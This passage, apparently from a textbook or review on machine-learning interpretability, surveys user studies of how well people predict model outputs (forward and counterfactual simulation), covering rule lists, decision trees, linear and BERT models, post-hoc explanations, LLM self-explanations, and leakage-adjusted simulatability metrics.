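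One possible reason is that each row states its conditions in full. A reader can match Mr Hale to the bottom row without remembering which rules have already failed. That advantage may not carry over to bigger models, because a table can grow very fast. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and unless many of them can share a row, the reader must search a long table.

When people can see a small model while predicting its output, they are often about equally accurate whichever model they see, so it is worth also recording their time and confidence. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, people answered nearly every question correctly with every form, but they rated all three simplified rules as easier to understand than the longer formula.

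Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, found much larger differences with harder questions. They showed each of 47 students from a Stanford data-mining course either a decision set or a rule list. Algorithms had learned both models from the same medical records to predict which of six diseases a patient had.

Ten questions were true-or-false. Each gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether they were enough to be sure of a particular disease. For example, one rule in a decision set predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over who have a respiratory illness. If the question mentions only the smoking and the illness, the answer is "false", because the patient may be younger. This is harder than ordinary forward simulation, since the student has to consider every patient who fits the partial description. Two more questions asked students to describe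 in writing which patients the model assigns to a given disease. Two evaluators marked these answers, and the researchers left out those on which the evaluators disagreed.

| Task | Measure | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Written description | Average time, correct answers only | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
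| Written description | Average length, correct answers only | 31 words | 121 words |

Most students described both kinds of model as a collection of separate conditions that each lead to the disease. That description fits a decision set, but it is incomplete for a rule list, where each rule applies only if none of the rules above it did. The students in the study by Bastani and colleagues had the same difficulty with the diabetes rule list.

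It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the format itself. The algorithm behind the decision set explicitly favoured short rules that rarely overlap. The set's 12 rules averaged 3.2 conditions, while the list's 11 rules averaged 8.5, counting inherited conditions. The times and lengths for correct descriptions of the rule list also come from very few responses, only around eight if the two groups were about the same size.

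The marking also favoured decision sets. A decision set needs a tie-break when a patient fits rules for two different diseases, and a default when no rule fits. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that these decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The marking guidelines asked students to explain the rules for a disease and their logical structure, so a student could apparently get full marks without mentioning tie-breaks. Someone who relied on such a description would be wrong about some patients who fit rules for two diseases. The 81 per cent therefore shows that students could restate the rules, but not that they could predict what the model would do with every patient.

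### What people remember of trees and weights

In those experiments, the model stayed on the screen. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had the same people predict both with the explanation in view and from memory. They trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible, using six attributes. They then approximated each network in two readable forms, a decision tree and a weighted sum. The trees were two or three questions deep, and the sums had three or six weights.

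Each of the 340 online participants saw trees, weights or a random mixture of the two. Over 40 trials they predicted the network's output, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes without it, and saw the right answer after each trial. The researchers chose cases so that the two outputs were equally common and the explanation matched the network's output 90 per cent of the time. A participant who guessed would score about 50 per cent, and one who followed the tree or calculated the sum perfectly would score 90 per cent.

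With the tree in view, participants got 78.7 per cent right for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wine, but only 63.9 per cent for both from memory. Participants who worked with weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. For wine, they scored 72.3 per cent from memory, significantly better than those recalling a tree.

A preliminary study, in which 24 students did similar tasks while thinking aloud, suggests why trees are harder to remember. At every step of a tree, students had to remember the right attribute, threshold and branch. One remembered a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. Students with weights often skipped the arithmetic and remembered only which way attributes pushed the prediction, which people can use even if they forget all the numbers. For example, they remembered that high alcohol and low "vinegar taint" pointed to the same class.

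Hiding the weights may have made so little difference because participants' scores had little room to fall. For mushrooms, they scored only 65.6 per cent with the weights in view. If they were already ignoring most of the weights then, a similar score from memory does not mean that they had learned the formula.

Participants who could see the tree also scored lower than one might expect with such small models. They had passed screening questions that excluded another 300 people, yet they scored 11 to 15 points below the 90 per cent they would have earned by following the tree without error. Misreading may not explain the whole gap, because participants saw from the feedback that the tree was sometimes wrong about the network, and some may have deliberately departed from it.

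Earlier comparisons of rules and weights had conflicting results. Slack and colleagues found that people simulated a tree better than a logistic regression, while other researchers found an advantage for weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the better format depends on the data. Weights did better on the wine data, where the pattern was closer to a simple sum. The mushroom data were less linear, and people with the tree in view beat people with the weights in view by 13 points. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may have helped. If the better format does depend on the data, a designer who wants people to predict a model's outputs would have to choose the format for each dataset and consider whether those people will have the model in front of them.

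### A linear model that people could not predict

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested a linear model with a weight for every word in its vocabulary. The model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake and was right 87.8 per cent of the time. People are right only about 60 per cent of the time, so participants had few useful intuitions about the task. The study ran the same test with BERT, a large neural network for language, which was right 89.8 per cent of the time.

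Their design gave people unusually good opportunities to learn. A participant read a review and guessed whether the model would call it genuine or fake. The participant then saw the model's answer and its confidence, and had up to three minutes to lower that confidence by editing the review without changing the experience it described. For instance, participants could change "My husband and I" to "we", but they could not invent rude staff. The prediction and confidence updated as the text changed. On average, participants made 7.5 edits per review and so saw the model's response to about 225 texts.

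Participants saw explanations only in the training rounds. In most groups, the explanations highlighted the words that counted most towards the prediction, and the highlights updated with each edit. A test review without explanations followed every two training reviews, up to a total of 20 training and 10 test reviews. This alternation was meant to reduce a problem in Hase and Bansal's earlier experiments, where participants found it hard to remember what they had learned until a separate test at the end.

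The study had 173 participants in seven groups. For the linear model, one group saw no explanation and another saw the words highlighted according to their weights. BERT has no such weights, so the researchers tried several post-hoc explanations. LIME fits a small linear model to BERT's behaviour on slight variations of one review. Integrated gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual review. The remaining groups saw the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class.

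| Model | Explanation in training | Correct predictions | Test reviews flipped to the other class | Confidence removed in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
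| BERT | The same weights and 40 strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. For the linear model, Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of seeing the weights at 2.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.1 to 6.7, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The score includes guesses from the training rounds, because participants always guessed before they saw the explanation. Guesses from the first few reviews, when nobody had learned much, will have pulled all the averages towards 50 per cent and could hide some late improvement.

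Editing gave different results. During training, people who could see the linear model's weights flipped 36.7 per cent of its predictions, compared with 8.2 per cent for those who could not. In the test rounds, when the highlights were gone, the two groups flipped about the same share of reviews, though the group that had seen weights lowered the model's confidence by about three points more. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5 per cent level in its text but only at the 10 per cent level in its table of estimates, so it is borderline at best. The 40 strongest words had a much larger and clearly significant effect on editing BERT's reviews.

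### Why readable weights may not help

A linear word model computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where b is a constant, xⱼ measures how prominent word j is in the review and wⱼ is the weight of that word. If the score is positive, the model says "fake". Each weight has a plain reading, such as "this word makes a review look fake". But n is the size of the vocabulary, which runs to thousands of words, and an ordinary review may contain 80 or 90 of them.

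Suppose a participant has correctly learned that "my" and "family" are strong signs of a fake review. In a new review, they add 0.5 and 0.4 to the score, and the constant is zero. The other 80 words subtract an average of 0.015 each, or 1.2 in total. The score is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the model outputs "genuine". The participant predicts "fake", although everything she has learned about the model is true. She is wrong because the other 80 words together outweigh the two she learned, even though each has too little effect to be worth remembering.

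Editing requires much less knowledge. If the model calls a review fake with a score of 0.6, then deleting "my" and "family" lowers the score by 0.9 and flips the prediction. The participant does not need to know what the other words contribute, because each word adds the same amount to the score regardless of the others. When Arora and colleagues designed the task, they reasoned that people might learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how all the words combine.

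Participants in this study also never had the complete list of weights. They saw highlights on 20 training reviews and on their own edits of those reviews, and the test reviews would have contained words they had never seen highlighted. The result therefore concerns what people learn from samples of a linear model's workings. A person with the full list and a calculator could compute every prediction, but at ten seconds a word, a review with 90 different words would take 15 minutes. Such a model is hardly simulatable by Lipton's standard of reasonable time.

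A model can be hard to simulate even with far fewer than a thousand terms. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could simulate a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight. A designer could train the review model to use only a handful of words, though it would probably catch fewer fake reviews.

Arora and colleagues recommend that future studies include editing tasks, because these revealed differences between explanations that forward simulation did not. Across the five BERT groups, the share of correct predictions ranged only from 56 to 61 per cent, while the share of test reviews on which people's edits flipped the model's prediction ranged from 8 to 32 per cent.

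## Predicting how the output changes when the input changes

The loan list refused Mr Hale, who has one missed payment, an income of 45,000, debts of 12,000 and two years in his job. If he paid his debts down to 8,000, the income-and-debt rule would apply and the output would change to "approve". If he had no missed payment, the output would stay the same, because he would still owe too much for the second rule and have too few years in his job for the third.

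Both questions test counterfactual simulation, in which a person predicts whether or how the model's output changes when the input changes. The person usually sees the original input, the model's output for it and the changed input. The score is again the share of predictions that match the model. Experimenters can choose the changes so that half of them flip the output, which stops people from scoring well by always answering "no change".

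Running the list once for Mr Hale produces only "refuse". To answer his questions without running it again, the loan officer has to know which facts the refusal depended on and where the thresholds lie. Mr Hale's debts are 2,000 above a limit that affects the decision, while his one missed payment is already below the limit of three, so removing it has no effect. An applicant who asks why the bank refused him wants to know this kind of thing.

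An officer with the list in front of her can get around the test, though, by applying the list again to the new numbers, which makes the question another forward simulation. The question is harder when recalculating is slow, when she cannot see the model, or when she has to find the change herself. She cannot learn from a single run what would get Mr Hale approved. She has to search the list to discover that either debts below 10,000 or three more years in his job would be enough. Hase and Bansal supplied the changes and asked only for predictions because such answers are easier to collect in large numbers.

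### The model's response and the world

Lower debts turn the refusal into an approval, but this is a fact about four lines of text. It doesn't show that lower debts would make Mr Hale more likely to repay. Past borrowers with small debts may have repaid more often because they were careful with money. If Mr Hale clears 4,000 of his debts with a private loan from his brother, the output changes, but he owes as much as before.

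Counterfactual questions also hold the other inputs fixed, but in practice inputs often change together. Suppose the job rule approves an applicant with an income of 45,000, debts of 12,000 and six years in the job. If his income rises to 55,000 and nothing else changes, the output stays "approve". But if he gets the raise by moving to a new employer, his years in the job drop to zero and the output changes to a refusal.

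People do confuse questions about the model with questions about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, explanations of how an AI system's prediction would have changed made people more likely to view the system's inputs as causes in the real world. In the second, reminding people that such systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, could weaken this effect. Instructions therefore need to make clear that participants are predicting the model's output.

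### A what-if test of three models

Slack and colleagues ran a large test of both kinds of simulation in 2019. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with the flow-chart tree and the arithmetic worksheets for the logistic regression and the small neural network.

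The researchers trained the models on synthetic data with two, three or five unnamed numerical inputs, so knowledge of the subject couldn't help participants. For each model, a participant first worked out the yes-or-no output for one set of numbers. Then one of the numbers changed, for example from −85 to −89, and the participant gave the new output. The worksheets showed participants' earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Half of the right answers were "yes", and half of the changes flipped the output, so guessing or repeating the first answer would be right no more than half the time on average.

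| Model | First output correct | What-if answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models on both questions. Accuracy on the first question did not differ reliably between logistic regression and the neural network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so alike, but accuracy on the what-if question did. Of the people who ran the tree correctly, 83 per cent also answered its what-if question correctly, compared with 61 per cent of those who ran the network correctly. Evidently, a person could fill in the network's worksheet without learning much about how its output would change with its input.

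Participants spent much less time on the what-if questions than on the first ones. Slack and colleagues infer that people reasoned from their earlier result instead of working through the whole model again. That seems likely for trees, where accuracy did not drop. For the network, only 54 per cent of answers were right, so people could equally have been quick because they were guessing.

Slack and colleagues found that people answered what-if questions about decision trees as accurately as they ran the trees on the original input, whereas Lage and colleagues had found lower accuracy on counterfactual questions about decision sets. The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Slack's participants always answered the what-if question just after running the same model on nearly the same input, so they already knew most of the path through the tree.

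### Whether beating a guess is enough

Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, and they tested accuracy on each task against the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Decision trees and logistic regression passed both tests, but the neural network passed only the first. They conclude that the results support the common belief that decision trees and logistic regressions are interpretable and neural networks are not.

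Beating 50 per cent is a low bar. Fewer than half of the participants answered both questions about logistic regression correctly, and pure guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. One way to see what the scores may mean is to suppose that a share k of people know the answer and everyone else guesses. Then

accuracy = k + ½(1 − k), so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

On the what-if question, k is about 55 per cent for trees, 25 per cent for logistic regression and 7 per cent for the network. Real participants don't divide neatly into those who know and those who guess, since some will have understood the task but made arithmetic mistakes. Still, a score of 62 per cent is compatible with three in four participants guessing.

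The score needed to pass also depends on the number of participants. With 930 participants, and after the researchers' correction for multiple tests, about 55 per cent is enough. With ten times as many, the network's 54 per cent would have passed too, although nobody would have understood the network any better. A statistically significant score is evidence that at least some people could do the task, which is a much weaker claim than that people in general can.

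The accuracy people need should depend on what they are using the model for. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a court's risk score for her client is correct, and to argue that a small change in the facts would have altered it. If she was wrong about 38 per cent of such changes, as participants were with logistic regression, she would do better to hire someone to run the model on a computer. Models can be compared without deciding what accuracy is required, since a model whose output people predict correctly 77 per cent of the time is easier to use than one they predict correctly 62 per cent of the time.

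### Counting the steps of a calculation

Slack and colleagues also wanted a proxy measure that would work for any type of model, so they chose the operation count, the number of elementary steps a program takes to run the model on one input. In their example, the same tree needs 17 operations for the input a = −80, b = 200, and 32 for a = −64, b = 115. The first input ends at a leaf five questions down, and the second at one ten questions down.

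At each branching point, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes the comparison. That is three operations per question, plus two at the leaf itself, so

operations = 3 × depth + 2,

which gives 17 for a depth of five and 32 for a depth of ten. For a tree, then, the operation count is the depth of the question in other units, and depth was already the property that mattered most in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues. Mr Hale's case takes 14 operations on the six-leaf tree version of the loan list, and an applicant with five missed payments takes five.

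Before collecting data, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate as the number of operations rose. People did take longer for all three model types, and some needed more than half an hour to simulate a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as operations rose for trees, but the researchers saw no clear trend within logistic regression or within neural networks.

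They suggest that those two types may have covered too narrow a range of counts, or that some participants had not understood the worksheets, either of which would have hidden any trend. The ranges for the two types also did not overlap, so lower accuracy for networks than for regressions could be due to the extra operations or to something else about networks. People consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the cause is also unclear there because no other model in the study was that big. The results therefore support using the count as a proxy measure to compare questions about trees, but they give much weaker support for using it to compare a tree with a network, which was the reason for having a general measure.

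### Testing people before and after an explanation

Participants in that study could see every step of the models. Hase and Bansal (2020) used neural networks whose workings people could not follow, and tested whether post-hoc explanations helped people predict the networks' outputs. One network classified short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, tested some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses.

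In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new cases without looking back. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations added, then predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students saw up to 32 cases with the model's predictions, each paired with a changed version, and predicted the output for the changed version. They then repeated the task while able to see an explanation of each original prediction.

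The researchers included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the truth. Half of the changed versions received the same prediction as the original. Students in different groups saw different explanations:

- LIME, which Arora and colleagues later used on BERT, listed five inputs with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever the rule holds.
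- Prototype used a separate network that classifies a case by its most similar stored example, and displayed that example.
- Decision Boundary listed a series of edits that would flip the output.
- Composite combined all four.

Before seeing explanations, students averaged 63 per cent on the reviews and 71 per cent on the income records. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards. Its first two columns combine both tests and its last two combine both datasets, so every response counts twice.

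| Explanation | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on the income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test, were significant at the 5 per cent level. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one significant result in 20 comparisons by chance, and neither of the two would remain significant under a correction as strict as the one Slack and colleagues used. The 95 per cent intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the study cannot rule out useful effects for most of the other methods.

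All five methods show a gain in the counterfactual test, but only LIME shows much gain in the forward test. Students could see the explanations while making counterfactual predictions but had to remember them in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. Students may also have done better because they were seeing the same cases a second time. Nobody repeated the test without explanations, so the design doesn't rule this out, although the flat results in the forward test suggest that repetition alone did not help much.

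An explanation can fail to help people predict how the output changes when the input changes. In one case, the model gave a positive label to a review that began "A bittersweet film". When three words were replaced, including "bittersweet" with "teary", the label became negative. After seeing explanations, people predicted the new label correctly in only 7 of 13 responses. Anchor had given the single word "bittersweet" as its rule, which describes what the model does when the word is present but not when it is absent. Similarly, the income-and-debt rule that approved Ms Reed in the loan list does not show what happens if her debts rise to 20,000.

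The changed review also described the film as "vibrant with devoid events", a phrase critics wouldn't use. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs, arguing that a model will still produce an output for them and people should be able to predict it. A bank might reasonably care more about changes that could happen to an applicant.

### Language models that explain themselves

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasons a large language model writes for its answers help people predict its other answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and gave the reason that the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The reason was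 coherent and factually correct, but it led to a wrong prediction.

Chen and colleagues score an explanation in two ways. They take a set of related questions and keep those for which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is the share of these on which the implied answer matches the model's:

precision = implied answers that match the model ÷ all implied answers.

Generality measures how varied the questions are:

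generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked if eagles can fly, and gives the reason that all birds can fly. This reason implies that the model will also answer "yes" for sparrows, robins, penguins and ostriches. If it answers "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others, precision is 50 per cent. If it answers "yes" for all four, precision is 100 per cent even though the reason is false, because precision measures how well the reason predicts the model's answers. The reason "all eagles can fly" could be just as precise, but it would apply to fewer questions and so have lower generality.

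The main experiment used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They had to stick to the explanation where it was relevant and fill gaps with their own common sense. More than 40 per cent of the questions were excluded because the explanation implied no answer.

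Precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model generated its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or a justification afterwards. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. Precision barely correlated with an explanation's generality or with how plausible people found it. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour predictable.

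### When the output is a paragraph

Nobody can predict a whole paragraph word for word, so this test has to be adapted for longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided each explanation into small units of information. For example, if the model explains that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations, then its summary of another article containing both should include both. They measured precision as the share of these units that appear in the new output.

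Student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for news summaries and replies to medical questions. The ranges cover reasoning given before and after the output.

| Task | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that language models describe their behaviour better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. However, they told the model to keep its summary explanations abstract and to base its medical explanations on details of the patient's question, so much of the difference in generality came from the instructions. The automated step that split explanations into units also worked for 96 per cent of the summary explanations but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. When they generated new outputs with the explanation in the prompt, precision rose to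 1.00, so they attributed the low medical scores to the model's behaviour. That check shows that a perfect score is possible, but the faulty splitting could still have distorted the medical scores.

High precision can also come from predictions that a reader could have made without the explanation. For example, a reader could have predicted that a news summary would include the key event, because almost any competent summary does.

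### Comparing predictions with and without the explanation

The same doubt applies to the 80 per cent that Chen and colleagues found, because they did not measure how well people would have done without the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of StrategyQA questions, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, then after seeing its explanation as well.

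Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With about 700 predictions in each round, that is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gains as modest and uneven, yet conclude that explanations help people understand the model. Their results for human readers give little support for that conclusion.

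Volunteers' accuracy depended far more on how the researchers changed the questions than on the explanations. Volunteers with explanations were right 84 per cent of the time when a word such as "all" became "some", and 40 per cent of the time when the new question reversed an assumption. When GPT-4 wrote the questions, as it did in the study by Chen and colleagues, they were right 47 per cent of the time. They had to guess on every question, even when the explanation did not settle it, which may account for much of the shortfall from 80 per cent.

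Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that many of the questions in the earlier work test something other than the explanation. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The reader must then predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, but the explanation does not include the weight the model would assign to the bill. Instead of using such questions, they drew pairs of real cases from existing datasets, such as two heart patients whose records differ in at most two respects, much like Mr Hale with and without his extra debt.

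They tested 18 language models on 7,000 such pairs, with other language models in place of human predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they close 9 of the remaining 30 percentage points, a gain of 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent on this measure, which corresponds to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It selected carrying straight on, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it selected swerving.

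Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by only 2 to 4 points, out of a total gain of 30 to 36 per cent, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. Giving an automated predictor Llama 3's chain of thought raised its matches with Llama 3's answers to other questions on the same passage by 24 points. The same text also raised its matches with other models' answers by an average of 18 points, presumably because it contained useful information about the passage.

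Training models to explain themselves better has not reliably solved the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied cases in which language models behaved oddly or made mistakes, and used five other models, from weak to strong, as predictors. It reports that before this training, the models' explanations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. After training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the output that were often wrong.

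## Prior knowledge, leaked answers and language models as test subjects

People can often predict a model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If the model is usually right, they can solve the task themselves and predict the correct answer. If an explanation states or hints at the output, they can get the answer from it. Language models that replace human subjects can take the same shortcuts, and recent tests suggest that they often do.

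### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

Suppose the loan list is right about 85 per cent of applicants. A loan officer who could always tell who will repay would match its output 85 per cent of the time without ever having read it. The simplest correction is to subtract the score people would get anyway, without the rescaling that Mayne and colleagues used:

explanation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

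If officers who have never seen the list match 80 per cent of its outputs and officers who have studied it match 84 per cent, only the four-point gain can be due to the list.

Experimenters can also make prior knowledge less useful by choosing more cases that the model gets wrong. If half of the test cases are model errors, then

score = ½ × share of correct outputs matched + ½ × share of errors matched.

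Someone who always gives the true answer matches every correct output and no errors, and so scores 50 per cent. To score 70 per cent, a participant must match at least 40 per cent of the errors, because ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70. If she matches only 90 per cent of the correct outputs, she must match half of the errors.

A person can score 70 per cent on such a test without knowing anything about the model, because people and models often find the same cases hard. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is fooled by sarcasm. A reader who has never seen the model may give the true answer for 90 per cent of the plain reviews but be fooled by half of the sarcastic ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, she scores 70 per cent. Including more of the model's errors lowers the score of someone who solves the task perfectly, but the experimenter still needs a group without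 explanations to find out how well people predict the model on their own.

### Explanations that give the answer away

People may predict a model's output better with an explanation than without one and still not understand the model. If a loan officer reads that an applicant "did not meet the bank's requirements", she can correctly predict "refuse", but she has learned nothing about missed payments or debt. Researchers call this leakage because the explanation reveals the output.

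Simply excluding such explanations would not solve the problem, since good explanations leak too. "He has five missed payments, and the list refuses anyone with three or more" gives the output away and also states the rule. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer in about 85 per cent of cases in one dataset and 97 per cent in another. They wanted a score that would credit an explanation for its content without rewarding it just for revealing the output. They calculate it as follows:

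1. The simulator, a person or another model, predicts the output from the input alone.
2. It predicts the output from the explanation alone. If this prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. It predicts the output from the input and the explanation together.
4. Each case scores 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.
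5. The researcher averages these scores separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
6. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the mean of the two averages, however many cases each group contains.

The table shows an invented test with 100 applicants.

| Explanations | Cases | Right from the input alone | Right from both | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | +20 points |
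| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

Accuracy rises from 72 to 86 per cent, so the plain explanation gain is 14 points. LAS is only ½ × (20 − 10) = 5 points, because the explanations raise accuracy by 20 points when they reveal the output but lower it by 10 when they do not.

Hase and colleagues applied the measure to two tasks. In the first, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second consists of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. As the simulator, they used T5, a pretrained language model, which they trained to predict the model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation so that T5 learned to use both. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent intervals, and accuracy is T5's accuracy when it had both the input and the explanation.

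| Source of the explanation | Sentence pairs: accuracy | Sentence pairs: LAS | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, explaining their own answers | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Separate model, one explanation per possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| Separate model, from the question alone | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
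| Same model, given its own answer | 100.0% | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Same model, from the question alone | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

On the commonsense questions, the explanations with the highest accuracy had a LAS close to zero. On the sentence pairs, one kind of explanation had 93.7 per cent accuracy but a strongly negative LAS, because the explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. Accuracy alone would have made both kinds look helpful.

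LAS has weaknesses too. With three possible answers, a simulator that guesses from a useless explanation will be right about a third of the time, so some explanations count as leaking by luck. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that weighting the two groups equally is also a problem when nearly every explanation leaks. Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations merely state the output, and the simulator is right 70 per cent of the time without them. The leaking group shows a gain of 30 points. If the one remaining explanation makes no difference, LAS is 15 points, about the same as for the human explanations of commonsense answers. LAS rises to 65 if that explanation helps the simulator and falls to −35 if it misleads it.

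T5 was also an imperfect substitute for people. Three of the researchers acted as simulators themselves, giving 1,800 responses across 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their LAS scores for individual cases agreed less (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that corrected a prediction by T5, only 50 also corrected a person's. Most of the others made no difference to the person, often because they could already predict the output from the input.

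Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from crowdworkers, but the ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the output from the explanation alone, so a researcher who asks people which explanations they prefer may be rewarding leakage.

### Withholding explanations during the test

Pruthi and colleagues replaced human subjects with a second model, the student, and trained it to copy the outputs of the original model, the teacher. Some students also learned from explanations that marked the 10 per cent of words that supposedly mattered most, and one training method pushed them to give those words more weight. At test, every student received only a new film review. This avoided leakage because an explanation of one review cannot reveal the teacher's output for a different one.

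To check that leaked answers no longer raised scores, the study included explanations that were just a code. They marked the first words of a review if the teacher's output was positive and the words after them if it was negative. A simulator that saw this code at test could score 100 per cent. Under the study's method, students trained on 1,000 reviews without explanations matched 91.5 per cent of the teacher's outputs, but those trained with the code matched 82.8 per cent. Students matched 91.3 per cent when trained with explanations from LIME, and 93.9 per cent when the marked words were those with the highest attention weights inside the teacher.

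The score also depended on the quality of the explanations. Students' accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the words that human experts had marked. The explanation methods mostly ranked in a similar order with different student models, though agreement was only moderate when the researchers changed both the student and how it was trained.

The same ranking may not hold for people. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations, then tested them on 20 more without explanations, half of which the teacher model had got wrong. Workers shown randomly marked words scored 75 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for attention and 68 per cent for LIME, but none of the differences was significant. With about ten workers per group, the study could have missed a real benefit, but it provides no evidence that the explanations that ranked highest for student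 models help people.

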